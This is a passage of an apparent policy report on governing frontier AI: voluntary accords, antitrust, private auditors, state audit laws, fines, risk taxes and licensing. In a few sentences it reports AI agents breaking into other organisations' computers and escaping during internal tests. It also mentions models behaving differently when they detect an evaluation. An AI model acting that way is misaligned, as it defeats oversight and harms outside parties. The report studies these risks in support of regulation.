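Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster.

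METR's findings also bear on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figures are not enough to settle this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice, and METR used a later baseline than the policy does. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue its published safety goals, but no longer to make a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

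Amodei stood by his proposal in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. On the day the company went public, he compared AI progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. Anthropic would "maybe" drive at only 90 while it worked out how to go faster safely, the Los Angeles Times reports. Taken literally, 90 is one and a half times the old speed, while METR's estimate for October was about twice the old speed. Anthropic has not published a limit on its own speed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping to one.

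### The White House accord

The broadest voluntary agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it, as did President Trump. The one-page text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, asks each company for four layers of control:

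- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

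The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

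The accord goes further than the promises of 2023 because it involves an outside auditor and the board in checking. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply with very different checks. The accord also does not specify what happens to a company that ignores its auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

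### What an agreement to slow down would need

Companies can only enforce a limit on the speed of AI development if they can measure that speed. If developers had agreed to improve their models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3 would not have established whether the company had complied, even though METR had 11 weeks with its internal data. Training compute is easier to measure, but METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a limit on that growth might not have prevented it. Gan models a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for capability research. Inspectors would have to decide which experiments count as capability research, and many experiments serve both safety and capability.

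Each company also needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to the limit. A public report with most of the evidence removed gives them little reassurance, but they might learn from a full report how to go faster. An evaluator could avoid this problem by seeing all the evidence and publishing only whether the company stayed within the limit. The other companies would have to trust that evaluator, so they would probably want a say in choosing it.

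Breaking the agreement has to cost more than it gains. If a company gains G by cheating and inspectors catch it with probability q, the penalty F deters it when

qF > G.

Suppose that secretly racing for two months is worth $5 billion to a company, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $10 billion. Embarrassment might cost a company that much if large customers left, but companies have weakened their earlier promises without losing nearly as much. A contract between the companies could set a financial penalty. They could also respond to cheating by all racing again, but that would punish the companies that had been careful as well as the one that cheated.

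Finally, the agreement has to cover every serious rival. The accord's signatories include five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades, and none from China or Europe. If the American companies have a large enough lead, an agreement among them could still work until the others catch up. Amodei does not expect voluntary cooperation to be enough. He calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative).

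### The antitrust problem

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output, and a shared limit on the development or release of new models could look like one. If companies jointly refused to deal with a developer that broke the limit, a court might treat that as an illegal boycott. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

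A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

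Other forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Competitors can usually share safety research, develop common tests and lobby for a law together, and any company may decide on its own to slow down. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, though a favourable answer does not prevent private lawsuits. They have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them at the time.

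Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress can create an exception to the Sherman Act, but President Trump's signature on the White House accord does not create one. The Defense Production Act, for example, gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they followed certain voluntary, government-sponsored agreements.

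Legal suspicion of such agreements has a reasonable basis. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies can bear the new burdens and start-ups cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. A common limit would tend to preserve that lead. An outside body could reduce the danger to competition by setting the limit, applying it only to the most capable models and keeping prices out of the discussion.

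### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

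INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other companies, to inspect each plant and grade it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes how the institute kept the grades from the public but revealed them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The other executives had reason to care, since another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The industry's own insurer also took the grades into account.

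Peer pressure sometimes failed without the government. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left.

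The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme asked companies to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using official records of toxic emissions. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. They found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

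The comparison is not an experiment, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that the researchers could not measure. Emissions are also only one part of safety. The results describe the programme's first years, before the industry's trade association made outside certification compulsory.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Detailed rules for running a plant | General codes of practice | General controls, with no limit on speed |
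| Who checks | Visiting teams from the institute | Mainly the companies themselves | Internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Penalty | Peer pressure, insurance costs and a regulator that can close the plant | Little in practice | None |
| Coverage | All US operators of nuclear power plants | Members of the trade association | Six US companies |

Like nuclear operators, AI developers can suffer from one another's accidents. But most nuclear operators at the time were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes without losing sales. An AI developer that lets a rival's engineers inspect its work could lose its lead, so independent evaluators are more suitable. The evaluators would still need someone to act on their warnings. Insurers offer the largest developers too little cover to fill that role, and no American regulator licenses frontier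 models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

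## Can private auditors do the state's checking?

A government can give outside evaluators legal backing without hiring enough experts to inspect every model itself. It sets the required results, licenses private bodies to check whether developers achieve them, and lets each developer choose which licensed body to use. Supporters hope this will combine legal force, which voluntary accords lack, with technical skill that governments struggle to recruit.

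### Regulation as a market

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the general theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing how they would achieve it.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice.
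4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators compete on price and method, so they have a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. As long as the government can measure the required outcome, they can't win customers by relaxing it.

Outcomes are easier to measure for frequent faults than for catastrophes. Suppose the government accepts an annual risk of disaster of one in 1,000 for each developer, but the true risk is one in 100 at each of five developers. There is still a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster at any of them. The government can't wait for results, so it has to judge the regulators' methods, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to do without.

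### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight, but the scheme proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) is voluntary. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, but would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

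Ball would have private bodies certify whole companies instead of single models, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and any technical definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. He wants several bodies with different approaches, since nobody yet knows which works best. These bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

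Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned his proposal into model legislation. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from AI developers or other corporations.

The value of the protection depends on how often courts would otherwise make the developer pay. Suppose a developer expects to pay $400 million a year in damages for misuse, and certification would require it to spend $150 million a year on extra precautions. It will apply, because certification saves it $250 million a year. If victims can rarely prove their cases and the developer expects to pay only $40 million, it won't apply. The offer therefore attracts developers mainly where liability already gives them a good reason to be careful.

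Once certified, a developer has less reason to do more than the certifier requires. Suppose a new safeguard would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of damages for misuse. A developer that had to pay those damages would adopt it. A certified developer would not have to pay them, so it would wait until the certifier required the safeguard. The loss from waiting is small if certifiers update their standards quickly, as Ball expects, but large if they are slow or if developers can move to a certifier that requires less.

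### What California and Connecticut enacted

California considered a strong version of this bargain. An early draft of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators dropped both ideas before the governor signed the bill in September 2026.

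The final text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency judges the applicant's expertise and independence. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help it develop the criteria.

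Hiring an IVO is voluntary. A company that hires one may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from the company's AI, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must cover conflicts of interest, false statements, poor record-keeping and weak cybersecurity.

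A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more broadly. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may offer or carry out certain AI audits in California. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, strike the auditor off and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor can't take a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, giving auditors less reason to write a favorable report in the hope of being hired.

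Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), Connecticut will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 in which its consumer protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent and proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and ways to measure it. The applicants therefore draft the safety goals and the department decides which applicants to approve, although Fathom describes the state as setting the goals.

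A Connecticut certificate has limited legal value. A company can use it as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage of a kind the certificate covers. The company can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency, and loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

The department can drop an IVO whose checks are ineffective or misleading. It can also drop one if a certified model causes harm the IVO was meant to prevent and the accident reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. This second ground is close to judging auditors by their results, as in Hadfield and Clark's theory, but it applies only after an accident. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, so evaluators will probably have few accidents, if any, to examine.

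### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further by requiring audits. LegiScan records that its law, SB 315, passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

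The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that can't depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The auditor's report describes any failure to comply and, according to DLA Piper (2026), makes recommendations. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says.

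The auditor largely checks whether a developer has followed its own plan. The law requires each developer to write a safety framework that covers certain subjects, such as how it assesses catastrophic risks, but leaves many of the details to the developer. A company with modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release, when the developer has already replaced it.

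| | California, SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, if they are large |
| Who picks the auditor? | The company, among designated IVOs | The company, among up to five IVOs | The developer |
| Who pays? | The company may pay | Not specified | The developer |
| What does the auditor check? | The risks of an AI system | Whether a model meets the IVO's approved standards | Compliance with the law and internal controls |
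| What does a company gain? | Evidence in court, not conclusive | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Compliance with a legal duty |
| What controls the auditor? | The state can end its designation | The state can revoke its approval | Rules on competence and independence |

### Will auditors be lenient?

In all three states, the company being checked chooses the checker. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities chose which agency would rate them. An agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing business to more generous competitors. Competition is supposed to make private regulators better, but it can make them more lenient instead.

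A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because next year's contract still may. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth the same amount. If it fails one of them, that client leaves and the auditor loses one nth of its business. If it passes the client dishonestly, it loses its licence and all its business, but only if the state finds out, which happens with probability q. Honesty pays when

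q > 1/n.

An auditor with 20 clients will be honest if the state catches more than one false report in 20. With two clients, the state would have to catch more than half. With a single client, the threat of losing its licence is never enough, because that is no worse than losing the client. Few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in those companies will have few clients. An accounting firm with thousands of other customers has more to lose, though it may know less about AI.

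### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial that studied this problem. The Indian state of Gujarat required yearly audits by private firms for plants with a high potential to pollute. As in Illinois, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and studied 473 plants. They left about half under the existing system and changed the rules for the other 233:

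- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

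The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives mattered, not only the auditors' characters. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary from plant to plant). The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

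The trial is strong evidence that auditors can be badly misleading when companies choose and pay them, and that better rules can fix much of the problem. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so the trial can't show how well each would work alone. A government that assigned auditors at random but never repeated their measurements might see a smaller improvement.

Auditing an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke. The auditors in Gujarat had instruments and a legal limit, and mostly needed a reason to report honestly. An honest AI auditor may still not know whether a model is safe, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Better incentives can stop auditors from hiding failed tests, but they don't help where no suitable test exists.

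### Possible repairs

Random assignment stops developers from choosing their auditors. An auditor then loses no business by failing a developer, so in the formula above even a small chance of detection is enough to favour honesty. With so few developers, though, one auditor might inspect several direct rivals and learn their trade secrets. Developers could reasonably ask for strict confidentiality and a right to reject an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but an unlimited right to reject auditors would let developers choose them again.

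Paying auditors from a common fund would stop developers from rewarding a friendly auditor with higher fees. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. Someone would still have to divide the money among the auditors, and developers might lobby whoever did.

A second team could back-check some AI audits by rerunning a sample of the tests on the same model, or by looking for documents the first auditor missed. The auditor's overall judgement would be harder to check, because two competent teams could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk was acceptable. The state could reasonably punish an auditor for inventing a result, but not for every disagreement.

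None of the laws in Illinois, Connecticut or California requires random assignment or a common fund. California can investigate a complaint about an auditor, but someone has to notice the misconduct first. Routine back-checks would find some of the false reports that nobody complains about.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurers check them, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a developer's risk. Underwriters Laboratories, an American company that certifies the safety of electrical goods, began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the buyers are usually the ones at risk, which is often not true of AI.

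Weil accepts that for a loss too large to insure, an insurer would have no more at stake than an auditor working for a fee. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

### What the state still has to do

Weil also sees a circular problem in licensing private auditors. The government uses them because it lacks expertise, but it needs much of that expertise to tell a good AI audit from a bad one. The trial in Gujarat suggests a partial answer, since checking a random sample takes fewer experts than inspecting everyone. But the state still needs some experts who are good enough to challenge the auditors.

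Supervision also costs money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an early version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Connecticut must run its pilot "within available appropriations", so the department may have to pay for staff from its existing budget.

A state also has to decide whether to make certification compulsory. Careful developers have the most to gain from a voluntary certificate because they can earn it cheaply, while careless developers can carry on without one. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that would report to federal officials.

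Even a compulsory, honest audit only produces information. The plants in Gujarat had reason to act on their audit results because the regulator could order a polluting plant to close. Illinois can impose civil penalties on a developer that breaks its law, but private parties can't sue under that law. If an auditor finds a serious violation and the developer does nothing, a public official has to decide whether to act.

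## What can only governments do?

An auditor can discover that a developer has broken a rule, but only a public authority can order a developer to stop without the developer's prior consent. Governments have five powers that private parties lack, each addressing a different weakness of markets and voluntary agreements.

| Public power | Failure it addresses | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Bind companies that refuse to join | Careful companies lose ground to those that stay out | Statutes, fines, licences |
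| Compel information | Outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one | Document requests, inspections, incident reports |
| Raise money for public goods | Every developer benefits from safety research, but each would like others to pay | Taxes, grants |
| Permit or forbid agreements between rivals | Companies that slow down together may break antitrust law | Exemptions, merger control |
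| Negotiate with other states | A rule in one country does not slow developers in another | Treaties, inspections across borders |

Private parties have weaker versions of some of these powers. A contract binds only the companies that choose to sign it. A large customer can insist on seeing test results, but a developer can do without that customer. A donor can pay for research but cannot make developers share the cost.

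### How a binding rule changes the race

In the earlier example, each of the two companies did better by being careless, whatever its rival did. A careless company got 12 instead of 10 if its rival was careful, and 5 instead of 2 if its rival was also careless.

Now suppose a careless company can expect to pay fines worth 4. Its payoff falls from 12 to 8 if it alone is careless, and from 5 to 1 if both are. Being careful is now the better choice whatever its rival does, so the company no longer has to trust its rival to be careful too. Both companies end up with 10 instead of 5, and neither pays a fine. A company can therefore sincerely support a law that requires precautions it would not take alone.

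A law can also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey Congress's limit on how fast they develop AI have not agreed on that limit among themselves. Governments can forbid companies from using safety as a cover for agreements that keep prices high.

Governments can use public money in a similar way. The safety method described earlier would cost $300 million to discover and be worth $100 million to each of five developers. A government could charge each developer $60 million and pay for the research, leaving each one $40 million better off.

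### How large does a fine have to be?

As with penalties in an agreement between companies, the fine multiplied by the probability of detection has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. The maximum fines for frontier developers differ enormously:

- Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.
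- California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the figure Mowshowitz gives, amounts to about $67 billion a year. Three per cent of that is about $2 billion. Suppose a new model would raise sales by a tenth, or about $18 million a day, and Anthropic could release it early by breaking a rule. If regulators detected half of all violations, the maximum fines would deter these gains:

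| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters | How much earlier a release would earn that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $2 billion | $1 billion | 55 days |
| California, or New York for a first violation | $1 million | $500,000 | 40 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million | 2 hours |

The 10% and the chance of detection are assumptions. If regulators detected only one violation in ten, the European fine would deter only head starts of up to 11 days. The fine would also be smaller in practice for a company growing this fast, because it is based on the previous year's turnover, which is well below the current rate.

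The state fines deter some violations better than the table suggests. Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A developer gains little by filing a report late, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make it file on time. But that fine is far too small to deter a developer from hiding a test result that would delay a profitable release. The developer might still fear bad publicity, or that injured people would use the violation against it in court.

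A daily fine grows with the length of the violation. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation that lasted 100 days could then cost $100 million. With a 50% chance of detection, that fine would still deter only violations that gain the company up to $50 million, which is less than three days of the extra sales.

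Governments can exclude a model from a market, which can cost its developer much more than a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. If Anthropic earned 15% of its revenue in the EU (an assumption), a year's exclusion would cost it about $10 billion, five times the largest possible fine. But European businesses would also lose access to the model, so Anthropic might doubt that the Commission would exclude it.

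### What regulators can find out

The chance of detection depends on what regulators can see. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents, and can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model. A regulator can demand the kind of internal data that METR could see only with Anthropic's permission.

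The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

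In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

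These cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts reject this view, the Commission could do little about dangerous models that a company uses only internally, and even if they accept it, the Commission would have to wait until a model escapes before it could act.

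### Taxing risk

A government can also tax developers for the risks they create without forbidding anything. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity does to outsiders. For an uncertain accident, the tax would equal the expected harm, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the losses to others.

The company in the earlier example bears a tenth of the cost of a $100 billion accident, and its chance of causing one is $10 million divided by its safety spending. Without a tax, it spends $316 million on safety. A tax equal to the expected harm to others would be $2.85 billion at that level of spending, but only $900 million if the company spent $1 billion. With the tax, the company would minimise its total cost by spending $1 billion, which is also the best amount for society.

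The government would need to know the probability and the size of the harm. This company would spend only $436 million on safety if the government put the harm to outsiders at a tenth of the true amount, and about $3 billion if the estimate were ten times too high. Past accidents are a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened, and lives and the interests of future generations have no market price. The danger of a model also depends on who uses it and how well others can defend themselves. Developers know more about their models than a tax office does, and would gain from a low estimate.

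Computing power is much easier to measure. But developers use it for safety work as well as for making models more capable, so a tax on computing power makes both more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study when this helps. Developers in their model compete for a prize, and each divides its computing power between performance and safety:

performance = B·P^β

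safety = A·S^α / performance^θ

P and S are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents β and α measure how quickly each use produces results, and θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. The safety score is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a score of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance.

If identical developers all pay the same price, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only when

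θ > α/β.

This is because multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies a developer's safety score by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a score of 4 doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80% to 77%, so a tax that makes developers buy less computing power improves safety. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83%, and the same tax would reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real models, so their result does not settle whether a government should tax computing power.

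### Subsidies can backfire

Jensen and colleagues study a subsidy that gives one developer cheaper computing power without requiring the developer to use it for safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely because the developer may use most of it to improve performance, or its rival may cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely because the other developers can barely compete, so the favoured one can win easily while still doing extensive safety work. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that also wanted AI sooner for its own sake might keep rushing even without rivals.

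In the model, a government subsidy to the most cautious developer reliably improves safety only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the difference in beliefs is small, the subsidy often reduces safety. If the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often better. That developer takes fewer risks because it has less pressure to catch up, and its more worried rival is reluctant to cut corners in response.

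Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. They also mention a less risky approach for future research, in which a developer gets cheap computing power only if it commits to a certain level of safety. They cite a 2021 model by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and rewards for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can go far enough to hold back useful innovation.

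Governments can also pay outsiders to do safety work. The June 2026 draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, $300 million over three years. That averages $100 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every two days in the first half of 2026.

### Permission before training or release

A company that pays a tax or risks a fine can still go ahead with a model. Under a licensing system, it needs permission first, and it has to show that the model is safe enough rather than leaving the regulator to prove that it is unsafe.

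A government could require a licence for release, as it does for new drugs, but this would not cover harm done before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A licence for training would apply earlier, although regulators would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. They could assess the developer's security, its testing plans and the conditions under which it would stop training.

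An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that only regulation in advance can deal with a catastrophe. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is irreparable. The article proposes requiring developers to have a federal licence before they can sell shares to the public, and applying the same requirements to frontier work at companies already listed. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment and insurance scaled to plausible harms. Regulators could also order a pause that no computing contract could override. When Congress first allowed private nuclear power, in 1954, it required a licence.

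This is a strong argument against relying on damages, but licensing is not the only alternative. Fines for skipping a test and taxes on risk also work before anyone is hurt. Licensing is better when one mistake could be irreversible, because a developer that underestimates the danger, or is willing to pay the fine or tax, still cannot proceed without a license.

Whether a licensing review is worth the delay depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a three-month review costs a developer and its users $2 billion and catches half of the models that would cause a $1 trillion disaster. If one model in 200 is that dangerous, each review prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. If one in 2,000 is, it prevents only $250 million. People who disagree about licensing may mainly disagree about this probability, or about whether $1 trillion is far too low a figure for a disaster from which humanity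 could not recover.

A less demanding option is for governments to set a minimum standard that every model must meet, without approving each one. In Tsoy's model of providers and business customers, such a standard raises safety spending. A strict one also reduces profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive a provider out of the market. The model excludes catastrophes, so it cannot show whether preventing one would justify these drawbacks.

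Governments could also abuse the power to refuse a licence. Common Dreams warns that an administration could use it to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to take this risk seriously.

### US federal law in December 2026

The United States had no general federal safety law for frontier AI at the start of December 2026. The White House's March policy framework consists of nonbinding recommendations, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In May, the administration was considering requiring government clearance before some frontier models were released, but the September accord left the companies to regulate themselves.

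The government can still act on national security grounds, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. It also controls exports of advanced chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

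Congress had several broader proposals before it:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. One of its two lead sponsors was rewriting it in November to add audits of AI systems that help build new models.
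- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their advanced systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the summary of his bill defines partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". Courts would have to decide which tasks count, since existing models already outperform people at some.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which of the leading ideas could become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House. Congress was undecided whether a federal law should override state laws.

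### The case against regulation

Laws change much more slowly than AI. A House committee approved eleven AI bills in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the package, called the process "frustratingly slow". Meanwhile, Anthropic trained three unreleased models between the summer and October. Congress could write general duties into the law and let an agency update the technical details, but the agency would still have to consult, publish its rules and defend them in court.

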